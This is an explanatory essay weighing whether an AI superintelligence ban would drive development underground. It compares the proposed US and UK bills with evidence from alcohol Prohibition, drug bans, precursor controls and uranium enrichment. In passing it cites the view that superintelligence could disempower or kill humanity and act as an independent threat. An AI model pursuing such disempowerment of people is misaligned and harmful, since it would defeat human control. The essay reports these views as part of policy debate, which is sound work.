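# Alcohol, Drug and Uranium Analogies in the Argument That AI Bans Drive Development Underground

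## What is claimed when people say an AI ban would drive development underground?

An AI ban is a law or treaty that forbids the development of artificial intelligence above some level of capability. The proposals now before legislators would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some would also halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their successors. Many opponents expect such a ban to fail as they think alcohol Prohibition (1920–1933) and the drug laws failed. They expect the work to continue in secret or abroad, and worse people to do it. Supporters answer that frontier AI is more like enriched uranium than alcohol or drugs. Enriching uranium takes rare equipment and large plants, and they think similar requirements give governments a real chance of controlling frontier AI.

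Each precedent is shorthand for claims about how companies make AI and who would keep making it under a ban. Most of these are claims about matters of fact, and there is evidence relevant to them.

### The proposals

The current round of the argument began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement asks for a ban on building superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The statement includes no penalties or means of enforcement.

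Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a lower bar than the usual wording, "essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. Companies that break the law would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare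 with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's full text goes further than its summary. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, points out that it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen also notes that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, and concludes that the bill would outlaw AI the leading companies already have.

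In *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Joey Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI). Casar thought this bill might attract some Republicans.

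A parallel British bill is in a similar position. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom and create powers to monitor for them. It would also have Britain lead talks on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that this one will not get it, though ministers are exploring narrower measures.

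### What there is to forbid

Knowing what AI developers do helps clarify what "underground" could mean here. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of numerical settings called weights. Developers produce these weights through a training run rather than writing them by hand. This long computation starts with random values, has the model predict pieces of text or attempt tasks, measures the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. In a looser description, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that engineers "essentially grow AI systems out of enormous piles of data", and that even the developers cannot see how the result works.

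All this takes computing power, known as compute, most of which comes from specialized chips. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page by PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for a halt, proposes, among other limits, a cap of 10^25 arithmetic operations per training run. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts often use as a unit of account, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second on this kind of work. A single H100 would therefore need about 800 years to reach the cap, and ten thousand would need about a month. The cap dates from the era of GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that PauseAI uses as its other benchmark.

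A trained model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer suitable chips than it took to train. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A ban could stop new training runs, but it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

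A person might secretly run or modify an existing AI model, or train a better one. Running or modifying a model needs little equipment and looks a lot like keeping liquor at home. Most ban proposals target the training of better models, and the dispute over whether AI is more like liquor or uranium is about that activity.

The comparison with Prohibition also depends on how much a ban would take away from ordinary users. Prohibition removed a product that millions of people already bought. Most campaigners for an AI ban say they would leave existing products alone, and PauseAI promises in its *FAQ* that almost all current AI would stay legal. Under such a ban, people who want a chatbot could still use one legally. If Schlangen reads the Sanders–Casar bill correctly, it would cover systems already in use, which would make it more like Prohibition.

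### Who says it, and whether they mean Prohibition

The fullest version of the underground claim is an essay that appeared days after the October 2025 statement, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025). Its writer considers building superintelligent "mind children" a cosmic duty, and so would oppose a ban even if it worked. The practical argument runs like this. If the West banned the research, the work would migrate to less regulated countries, and China would speed up unchecked. North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence covertly. Criminals and terrorists "might develop black-market versions using leaked code or underground labs". The essay sums this up in a line adapted from the old slogan against gun control: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

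This is thin evidence. The only precedent the essayist discusses at any length is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause for six months and was ignored by them. The letter never became law. Its failure is a reason to doubt that a petition will produce a ban, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if a government enacted and enforced one. The phrase "leaked code or underground labs" also conflates the two activities just distinguished. A leaked model gives a criminal group roughly what the leak's victim had already built, whereas an underground lab would need the chips to train a superintelligence.

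Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a narrower case. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," he said in a statement issued the day of the Sanders–Casar announcement (ITIF, 2026). The statement warns of a strategic gift to Beijing but does not mention smugglers or hidden laboratories. Castro had also argued against a ban in an op-ed for The Dispatch. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports him as arguing that prohibition "would drive research underground", but the wording is Inside Telecom's. ITIF's summary of the op-ed contains only the more general claim that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind. A week after the announcement, the conservative site Townhall ran a column against a ban, *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI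 Superintelligence* (2026), which recommends regulation and security instead.

Neither the Mindplex essayist nor Castro, in the ITIF statement, mentions alcohol Prohibition. Others in the AI debate do, and they make different points.

John Villasenor invoked Prohibition in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 reply to the six-month pause letter. He took it as obvious that Washington would not mount "prohibition-era-style raids" against firms that might be training models without permission. He expected officials to rely on companies certifying their own compliance, and thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Development could move elsewhere as a result, but Villasenor describes a law that companies could quietly ignore where they are.

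The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's comparison is better known but less relevant to the claim that a ban would drive development underground. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he divides the people who supported Prohibition into "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, and "bootleggers", who stood to get rich selling it illegally. In the AI version, the bootleggers are large companies that lobby for regulation because it would protect them from startups and open-source rivals. These companies want the rules and would operate legally under them. Andreessen's argument is about who profits from regulation, and it could be right even if nobody ever trained a model in secret.

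In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the present races between AI companies and between superpowers to the races in prohibited narcotics and nuclear weapons around 1960, and concludes in favor of arms control.

The main proponents of the underground claim do not cite alcohol or drugs, but it is still worth testing the claim against them, partly because talk of black markets and outlaws implies the comparison. The better reason is that the argument depends on a familiar mechanism: demand survives the ban, lawful suppliers leave, and unlawful ones take over their customers. Historians and economists have studied this mechanism most closely in alcohol and drugs.

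Supporters of a ban take the worry seriously too. PauseAI lists "AI development might go underground" among the ways a pause could go wrong. The group writes that the potential benefits are so large that a rogue actor, probably a state, might develop AI in secret and get to superintelligence first.

### The uranium reply

The opposing analogy is stated most plainly in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the supplement's page *Can a technology really be stopped?* they call nuclear fission "the classic example of a regulated technology", because private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. They add that governments also restrict new drugs, house building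 and even hairdressing, in their view often far too much. They say a ban on advanced AI research could be narrow by comparison, since most people do not have dozens of top-end AI chips at home. On another page, *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they give the physical reason, which is that a cutting-edge model takes an extraordinary number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity.

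Miotti compares the industry behind advanced AI to the "largely traceable process" behind nuclear weapons. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines built by one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia produces most of the leading chip designs. The data centers draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* also used the nuclear analogy, summing up the senator's aim as making superintelligence "as radioactive as enriched uranium".

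Villasenor rejected this comparison in 2023. Uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it are hard to obtain, hard to work with and good for very little else. The ingredients of AI are data and computing power, which Villasenor's Brookings piece describes as "readily accessible" and useful for countless lawful purposes. On the figures above, it now looks doubtful that enough computing power for a frontier model is easy to get, because buying ten thousand chips is much harder than buying a few. The point about lawful uses is harder to answer, because an inspector has to tell a large data center that serves an existing chatbot from one that trains its successor, and the two may look much the same from outside.

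Ban advocates also acknowledge that their own analogy may hold only for a limited time. Miotti thinks that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that if people could ever train powerful AI on consumer hardware, preventive measures "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". They accept that some researchers might form an underground network to share results, but expect illegal research to move much more slowly.

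### Four predictions

The claim that AI development "would go underground" combines several forecasts, some of which could prove right and others wrong. Most of the people quoted above make only one or two of them.

A black market in inputs is the forecast closest to bootlegging. Legally made chips would be diverted to people barred from having them, or a lawful owner would secretly use chips for a banned training run, as Villasenor feared. A few hundred smuggled chips could run a stolen model, but a frontier training run takes many thousands working together. PauseAI expects that groups other than states could not gather enough chips in secret until at least a decade after the big companies could build human-level AI. It offers no calculation for that figure, and it claims only that tracking chip sales would expose "at least some" underground work.

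Secret state programs are a separate matter, because a government can commandeer chips, power and scientists and can shield a site from inspectors. The harder question may be whether a state would have a motive to build superintelligence in secret. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, argues that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to its builders as to everyone else, rather than a weapon that a country could wield. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise reply that no nation would if it understood the threat. This argument would deter only leaders who believe it, and a government that shares the Mindplex essayist's confidence in "good" superintelligence would still have a strong reason to cheat.

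Castro's complaint falls under relocation to permissive jurisdictions, meaning countries that stay out of a ban or do not enforce it. Developers there have no need to hide. This category covers two situations: Chinese laboratories continuing their existing work, and American companies or researchers moving abroad because of the ban. Only the second is displacement in the strict sense, though the first may matter more. Both objections apply mainly to a ban by one country, whereas the main campaigners want a treaty. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI even opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, arguing that it would not stop superintelligence.

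Another claim is that AI built under a ban would be more dangerous than AI built legally. The Mindplex essay predicts that a manageable risk would become uncontrollable because careful developers would leave the field to careless ones. A second argument comes from the "iron law of prohibition" in drug policy, which holds that stricter enforcement makes a banned product more concentrated. Some online commenters apply this to AI, arguing that developers short of chips would work harder to get more from each one, much as cannabis growers under pressure bred stronger plants. That should worry ban advocates in particular, because their uranium analogy would no longer hold if algorithms became efficient enough.

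These forecasts do not all reinforce one another. A company that can move openly to a permissive country has little reason to buy smuggled chips at a markup, while a treaty that prevents relocation leaves secrecy as the only option. Some evasion is certain under any law, so the useful question for each forecast is how much AI work would continue and how capable the resulting systems would be. An AI ban also has to meet an unusually high standard. A liquor law that halved drinking could reasonably be called a success even if illegal bars were common, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, an AI ban that stopped every project except one would only cause a delay.

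## What did alcohol and drug bans do to production?

Anyone who uses Prohibition as a warning against an AI ban assumes that Prohibition failed. It did fail politically. Americans repealed it after less than fourteen years, and by 1925 New York City alone had between 30,000 and 100,000 illegal bars. But economists still disagree about how much it reduced the making and drinking of alcohol. Drug laws have a worse record of reducing output, with exceptions. Some of these are closely relevant to AI because governments targeted an ingredient instead of the finished product.

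### What Prohibition banned, and how much people still drank

The Eighteenth Amendment and the Volstead Act, which spelled out its terms, took effect in January 1920. They outlawed making, importing, transporting and selling any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol. Owning and drinking alcohol remained legal under federal law. Churches kept their communion wine, doctors could prescribe whiskey, and factories went on making industrial alcohol. Grape juice also stayed legal, although it ferments into wine of about 12 percent alcohol if left for sixty days. Its output quadrupled during Prohibition, and shops sold grape concentrate with labels warning buyers which steps would make it ferment.

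Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so every figure for how much people drank during Prohibition is an inference. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates consumption from harms that officials did count: deaths from alcoholism and from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. It uses data from years when alcohol was legal to relate these harms to consumption, then applies that relation to the Prohibition years. By this estimate, drinking fell at once to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then climbed over the next several years to 60 or 70 percent. The black market therefore eventually replaced about half of the alcohol that the ban had removed.

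Miron and Zwiebel estimate that people drank about as much just after repeal in 1933 as in the last years of the ban, and that consumption took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. If the law had still been holding drinking down in 1932, one would expect a jump when it ended. The Depression may have prevented one by leaving people less money to spend on drink, and habits formed over thirteen years may also have lasted.

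Cirrhosis deaths are the most popular of these measures. They fall quickly when heavy drinkers stop, because their livers partly heal, but rise only years or decades after people take up heavy drinking. Cirrhosis figures would therefore show the 1920 drop in drinking promptly and miss much of the recovery. They were also already falling before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used state death rates and found that the states' own bans had made very little difference, while earlier federal measures against alcohol may explain part of the decline before 1920. They estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent.

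*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron suggests that drinkers may not have cared much about price, or that the ban may have given alcohol the appeal of forbidden fruit. Prices also may not have risen much, because bootleggers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. Miron thinks existing data give some support to the idea that prices rose little.

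The same economist contributed to both the estimate that drinking stayed about a third below its old level and the argument that it hardly fell. The evidence for a steep early drop looks fairly strong, because deaths, hospital admissions and arrests all declined, but the size of the lasting effect looks uncertain. None of these estimates supports the popular belief that Prohibition left the country drinking far more than before.

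The evidence on violence is thinner. The US homicide rate hit its high for the first half of the twentieth century during Prohibition and fell soon after repeal, which is consistent with the idea that people settle business disputes violently when they can't go to court. But the United States had no uniform national crime statistics before 1930, and some historians deny that crime rose at all. Repeal allowed a better comparison, because it required political concessions that ended restrictions in some places and left them in force in others. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) found that homicide fell in cities where repeal took effect.

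### Who made the liquor

Most of the large brewers and distillers left the business because their plants were impossible to hide and they had other assets to lose. Much smaller producers took their place. Households fermented wine and mixed "bathtub gin", and moonshiners ran stills in the Appalachian hills. Smugglers brought liquor across the long borders with Canada and Mexico and over thousands of miles of coast. Other bootleggers diverted industrial alcohol, which the government had ordered manufacturers to poison. The bootleggers hired chemists to remove the poison, the Treasury ordered deadlier additives, and as many as 10,000 people died from drinking the poisoned alcohol.

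None of this took rare equipment. Making drinkable spirits at home was easier than brewing good beer, and the prices of the time reflect the difference. Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, reports figures from Irving Fisher, an economist of the period who supported the ban and wanted to show that it was working. Beer prices rose by more than 700 percent, brandy by 433 percent and spirits by only 270 percent. Thornton attributes this to the fact that avoiding detection was a bootlegger's largest cost, and beer takes more space to make and move for the alcohol it contains. This also pushed people toward stronger drink.

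Fisher's prices seem to conflict with Miron's suggestion that alcohol did not become much more expensive. Fisher was looking for evidence of high prices, so his figures may be too high. But even if they are right, spirits rose to less than four times their old price, which many people could still afford.

The federal government never had the staff to close this many small operations. It opened 7,291 cases in the first half of 1920 and 29,114 in the first full fiscal year, and the numbers kept rising. New York and Maryland refused to help enforce the law. A household could enter the trade with sugar, yeast and a pot, so a few tens of thousands of cases a year could not much reduce the number of people in it.

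### Why drug bans raise prices without ending supply

Drug bans have lasted far longer than Prohibition did, and they show the same difficulty for the authorities more clearly. Most drugs are cheap to grow and refine, but they are expensive to buy because everyone who handles them charges for the risk of prison, violence or losing the goods. Economists call this a risk premium. Enforcement creates the premium, which keeps the price well above what a legal product would cost. But the premium also goes to the people who take the risks, and it pays for boats, bribes and new recruits.

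Cocaine is a good example of the proportions. According to Colombia Reports' *Cocaine trafficking*, at least 130,000 Colombian families live off coca, the shrub whose leaves yield the drug, and they receive a little under $1,200 a month each. That adds up to about $1.9 billion a year. Aranguren Hernández (2026), in *Cocaine trade overtakes oil as Colombia's largest export*, reports research from Eafit University that puts Colombian output in 2024 at nearly 3,000 metric tons and the revenue of the whole Colombian trade, trafficking included, at $16.5 billion. Dividing by the output gives these rough prices for one gram:

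| Stage | Dollars per gram | Share of street price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coca growers' receipts | 0.60 | under 1% |
| All Colombian revenue | 5.50 | about 7% |
| Street sale | 74 | 100% |

The street price comes from Trends MENA, which carried an AFP report on United Nations data for 2021. These sources cover different years, and dealers dilute what they sell, so the table's figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even large errors would not change the conclusion, because if eradication doubled what growers receive, it would add only about 60 cents to the price of a $74 gram.

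Seizures face a similar problem. Suppose a kilogram costs *c* to replace and the police seize a share *s* of all shipments. Each kilogram that arrives then costs the trafficker *c* / (1 − *s*), plus whatever the people who carried it charge for their risk. Take $5.50 a gram as the replacement cost. If police seized half of everything that left Colombia, traffickers would need to send two kilograms for each one delivered, and the replacement bill would rise from $5.50 to $11 a gram. They would have to lose nine shipments in ten before it reached $55 and began to threaten the business. (Couriers would ask for more money long before that, which is how enforcement raises prices in practice.)

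Police seize a lot of cocaine. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) finds that the amount seized closely followed the amount manufactured from 2005 to 2024, with a correlation of 0.95. Two quantities that both grow for twenty years will correlate anyway, so the correlation is little evidence about cause, but it is hard to see any sign in these figures that larger seizures held production down. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* finds no good evidence that arresting dealers or seizing drugs has a long-term effect on supply.

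The effect of enforcement on production also depends on how buyers respond to price. If a 10 percent price increase leads people to buy only 3 percent less, sellers take in 1.10 × 0.97, or about 1.07 times as much money as before, so enforcement has raised their revenue despite reducing the quantity sold. *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it* applies this reasoning to addictive drugs in general: a shortage raises retail prices, and the prospect of higher profits draws in producers and traffickers. But demand is not fixed. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* reports that heroin use clearly dropped when heroin became scarce in Australia around 2000 and its price rose, although some users moved to other drugs.

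### The balloon effect

When a government suppresses production in one place, growers elsewhere may expand to fill the gap. Writers on drug policy call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one spot makes it bulge in another. The AI equivalent would be developers in a permissive country taking up the work that a ban stopped at home.

The standard example is Andean coca in the late 1990s. According to UNIS Vienna's *Cultivation of coca bush in hectares*, a United Nations table for 1990 to 2004, cultivation fell by 105,900 hectares in Peru and Bolivia combined between 1995 and 2000 and rose by 112,400 hectares in Colombia, so the total barely changed. The match seems too close to be a coincidence, but totals alone cannot establish that the decline in Peru and Bolivia caused the growth in Colombia.

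| Hectares of coca | Peru | Bolivia | Colombia | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 115,300 | 48,600 | 50,900 | 214,800 |
| 2000 | 43,400 | 14,600 | 163,300 | 221,300 |
| 2004 | 50,300 | 27,700 | 80,000 | 158,000 |
| 2024 | 89,755 | 34,000 | 261,000 | 384,755 |

The next few years fit the theory less well. Colombia's coca area fell by 83,300 hectares between 2000 and 2004, while Bolivia and Peru together added only 20,000, about a quarter of Colombia's loss. Gusmão (2009), in *Para onde foi o efeito balão?* ("Where did the balloon effect go?"), calculates that the three countries' combined coca area averaged 207,000 hectares from 1990 to 2001 and 161,000 from 2002 to 2008, a drop of 22 percent. Planting in Bolivia and Peru did respond to pressure on Colombia, but by less than the balloon metaphor implies. In 2008, for instance, UNODC recorded a large decline in Colombia and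 increases of 6 percent in Bolivia and 4.5 percent in Peru.

The gains then disappeared, and world coca cultivation reached a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area of 2014, according to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*. Potential cocaine output more than quadrupled over the same decade, to about 4,100 metric tons, so each hectare now yields considerably more cocaine. Growth in the cultivated area has slowed, from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024.

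Most of the coca is in Colombia. It covered 204,000 hectares there in 2021, then the highest figure in two decades of monitoring (Reuters, *Colombia's potential cocaine production at record high, U.N. says*, 2022), and 261,000 by 2024 (McDermott and Garcia, *Can A New President's Hard-Line Approach Stop the Spread of Coca*, 2026). In Bolivia, UN figures show an increase from 34,000 hectares in 2024 to 36,400 in 2025 (Confirmado, *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron*, 2026). Bolivia has a legal market in coca leaf, but Vicent Fernández attributes the expansion mainly to cocaine (*Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand*, 2026). Erbol's *UNODC reporta aumento de cultivos de coca en el Trópico* (2026) reports an increase in the tropical part of Cochabamba and a decline in the Yungas valleys near La Paz.

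Peru, by contrast, has reduced its coca cultivation. *The coca paradox* (Hesketh, 2025) reports that the country forcibly destroyed about 27,000 hectares in 2024, up from 23,000 the year before. Peru's drug agency counted 89,755 hectares of coca in 2024 and said there would have been more than 125,000 without its efforts. Andina's *Peru reduces coca cultivation for second consecutive year* repeats that projection, which the agency had an incentive to overstate. By the summer of 2026, LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026) described a third straight year of decline. Determined eradication can evidently shrink one country's crop, but it has not stopped the regional total from reaching a record.

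### Fields that everyone can see

Coca survives even though its fields are not hard to find. According to UNODC's *Drugs Monitoring Platform*, the agency maps illicit crops with satellite images and works with the governments of all three coca-growing countries. It publishes the area of the crop every year, to the nearest hundred hectares or so.

The mapping leaves room for disagreement because satellites can locate coca fields much more easily than they can measure yields, and governments will contest figures that embarrass them. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, accused UNODC of applying yields from the most productive areas to poorer ones, and the dispute delayed the report on 2024 by eighteen months. McDermott and Garcia write that Petro had challenged findings of a 53 percent rise in cocaine output within a year. Latin America Reports' *Petro proposes end to UN cocaine monitoring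 in Colombia, citing inaccuracies* describes a rival aerial police survey that found the area under coca shrinking by more than half in three years.

But finding coca fields has never been the main obstacle to eliminating them. Colombia removed 96,115 hectares of coca by hand in 2008 and sprayed another 133,496, according to UNODC. The total is nearly three times the area under coca in 2004, so crews must have returned repeatedly to much of the same land as farmers replanted or their plants grew back. Colombia Reports notes that most coca grows in remote areas where the state is absent and people have no way into the legal economy. To stop coca growing for good, a government would have to control the territory and give growers another way to earn a living.

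Afghanistan is the counterexample. Its Taliban government banned opium poppy in 2022 and, unlike Colombia's, firmly controlled the main growing regions. UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* puts the world's poppy area at 113,800 hectares in 2025, 63 percent below 2022. Growers in Myanmar and Mexico, the other large producers, did not come close to making up the difference. The policy may not last, and a government that rules by force had means that others lack. Still, the ban caused a very large fall in the production of a profitable drug that farmers can grow with ordinary tools.

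The example of the coca fields weakens one common reassurance about an AI ban, Miotti's point that satellites can see data centers. A government could use satellites to find the data centers, but it would still need the power and the will to shut them down. The Afghan case suggests that a state with both can do a good deal to suppress even a product that is easy to make.

### Cutting off the ingredients

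Controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs, are among the drug policies most similar to controls on AI chips. Methamphetamine cooks in the 1990s needed ephedrine, a medicine ingredient made in factories, whereas coca farmers need land and labor. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports an investigation by the Oregonian newspaper, which argued that this dependence made the meth trade uniquely vulnerable to government pressure.

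In mid-1995, federal authorities moved against companies supplying ephedrine to the illegal market. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used California data to measure the effects. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions fell by 35 percent, and the share of arrestees testing positive for methamphetamine fell by 55 percent. These effects are very large for drug enforcement. However, property crime and violent crime did not decline substantially, which contradicts the Oregonian's claim that crime and addiction fell together.

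The shortage did not last. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* notes that prices were back to normal within four months. The health measures had nearly returned to their earlier levels after about eighteen months. Producers could rebuild the supply chain that the authorities had interrupted, because pseudoephedrine, a close relative of ephedrine sold in cold remedies, worked just as well, and there were other suppliers abroad.

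Later controls had mixed results. American states limited over-the-counter sales of medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that this cut the number of meth labs in a state by 36 percent, but they find no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. Users evidently replaced the supply from small domestic labs with supply from somewhere else. In the Czech Republic, where small-scale cooks had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found signs of more involvement by organized crime after similar rules, and no clear improvement in public health. Controls that stop small producers may therefore leave production to large criminal groups that are able to evade them.

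The most important recent case is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid lethal in doses of a few milligrams. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, Vangelov and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason for the drop in US and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions. They suggest that a "major disruption in the illicit fentanyl trade" began in mid- or late 2023, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". China is the main source of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

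The Canadian data matter because overdose deaths fell in Canada and the United States at around the same time, though the two countries have different police, treatment systems and drug policies. That points to a cause further up the supply chain. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) adds that fentanyl became weaker as well as harder to get, as would be expected if makers were short of chemicals. Driscoll (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where the study originated, presents it as evidence for precursor restrictions over domestic health or drug policy. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) goes further and credits diplomatic pressure. The original study's qualifier "possibly" is warranted, because the evidence that fentanyl became scarce is a good deal stronger than the evidence that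 Beijing made it scarce.

Critics doubt that scarcity explains most of the decline. A writer responding for the Cato Institute calls the paper excellent and accepts that a temporary shock may have contributed, but gives more weight to safer habits among users and wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds another possible explanation, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Both outlets oppose the drug war and would prefer not to see it succeed, but their objections are sound enough. Several of these changes happened at once, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

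The figures to the end of 2024 cover about a year and a half of decline, roughly as long as the health effects of the 1995 action lasted. They could reflect either a lasting change in the fentanyl trade or a shortage that traffickers had not yet overcome.

### When a ban on a consumer good leaks

People have evaded bans on alcohol and drugs most where a household or a small gang could make the product from common materials for a small fraction of its selling price. Bans reduced beer production more than spirits production because beer was bulkier. When producers have to work on a large scale, the police can find them more easily and the owners have more to lose.

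Bans also leak more when more people can replace those the police remove. Colombia has at least 130,000 coca-growing families, so one arrest makes no difference to the harvest. In Australia, by contrast, a few centralized networks brought large quantities of heroin to an isolated continent with fairly few users. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* concludes that law enforcement could play a part in the shortage under those conditions, but warns that most countries do not share them.

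People who drink or take drugs buy again every few days, which gives smugglers a steady income and lets a trade restart soon after a bust. Buyer and seller both want the sale to happen, so the police rarely get a complaint. Buyers who can switch to something legal or go without put much less money into evasion. For an AI ban, it therefore matters whether illegal developers could sell what they build or would have to rely on a patron who expects to use it.

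None of this matters much if the authorities where production takes place let it continue. New York did so by refusing to enforce Prohibition, and the Colombian state's absence from many coca districts has the same effect. A foreign government can also let production continue. The balloon effect is strongest when a neighboring country has suitable land, people with the right skills and no effective enforcement. Even then, expansion takes time. In the 1990s, Colombia took about five years to replace the production that Peru and Bolivia had lost.

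Controls on an ingredient can overcome some of these difficulties, because thousands of producers may depend on a handful of factories for it. The controls work until producers find another seller or another ingredient. Judging by the price of methamphetamine, controls on its ingredients in 1995 worked for four months.

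## How controllable has uranium enrichment been?

Enriching uranium took large plants that governments could find in 1945, but since the 1960s engineers have been able to enrich enough for a bomb in a building the size of a school cafeteria. Several countries have hidden enrichment work for years. Supporters of an AI ban cite uranium as a precedent on the grounds that enrichment takes large, detectable plants. Plant size can no longer explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the value of the precedent depends on what else has kept the number low.

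### Why enrichment is the hard step

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. The lighter one, uranium-235, sustains the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons need at least 90 percent. The isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants must separate them using a mass difference of about 1 percent.

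In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp call producing the explosive material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. That material is either enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms in reactors. Assembling the weapon takes much less space and is hard to observe, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

Enriching uranium to reactor grade (4 percent uranium-235) takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade (about 90 percent), because most of the heavier isotope has been removed by then. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of that isotope for each atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel has 24, and weapons-grade uranium has one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A country with a plant for making reactor fuel therefore already has most of what it needs to make bomb material, and it can legally own that plant.

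### From 44 acres to a cafeteria

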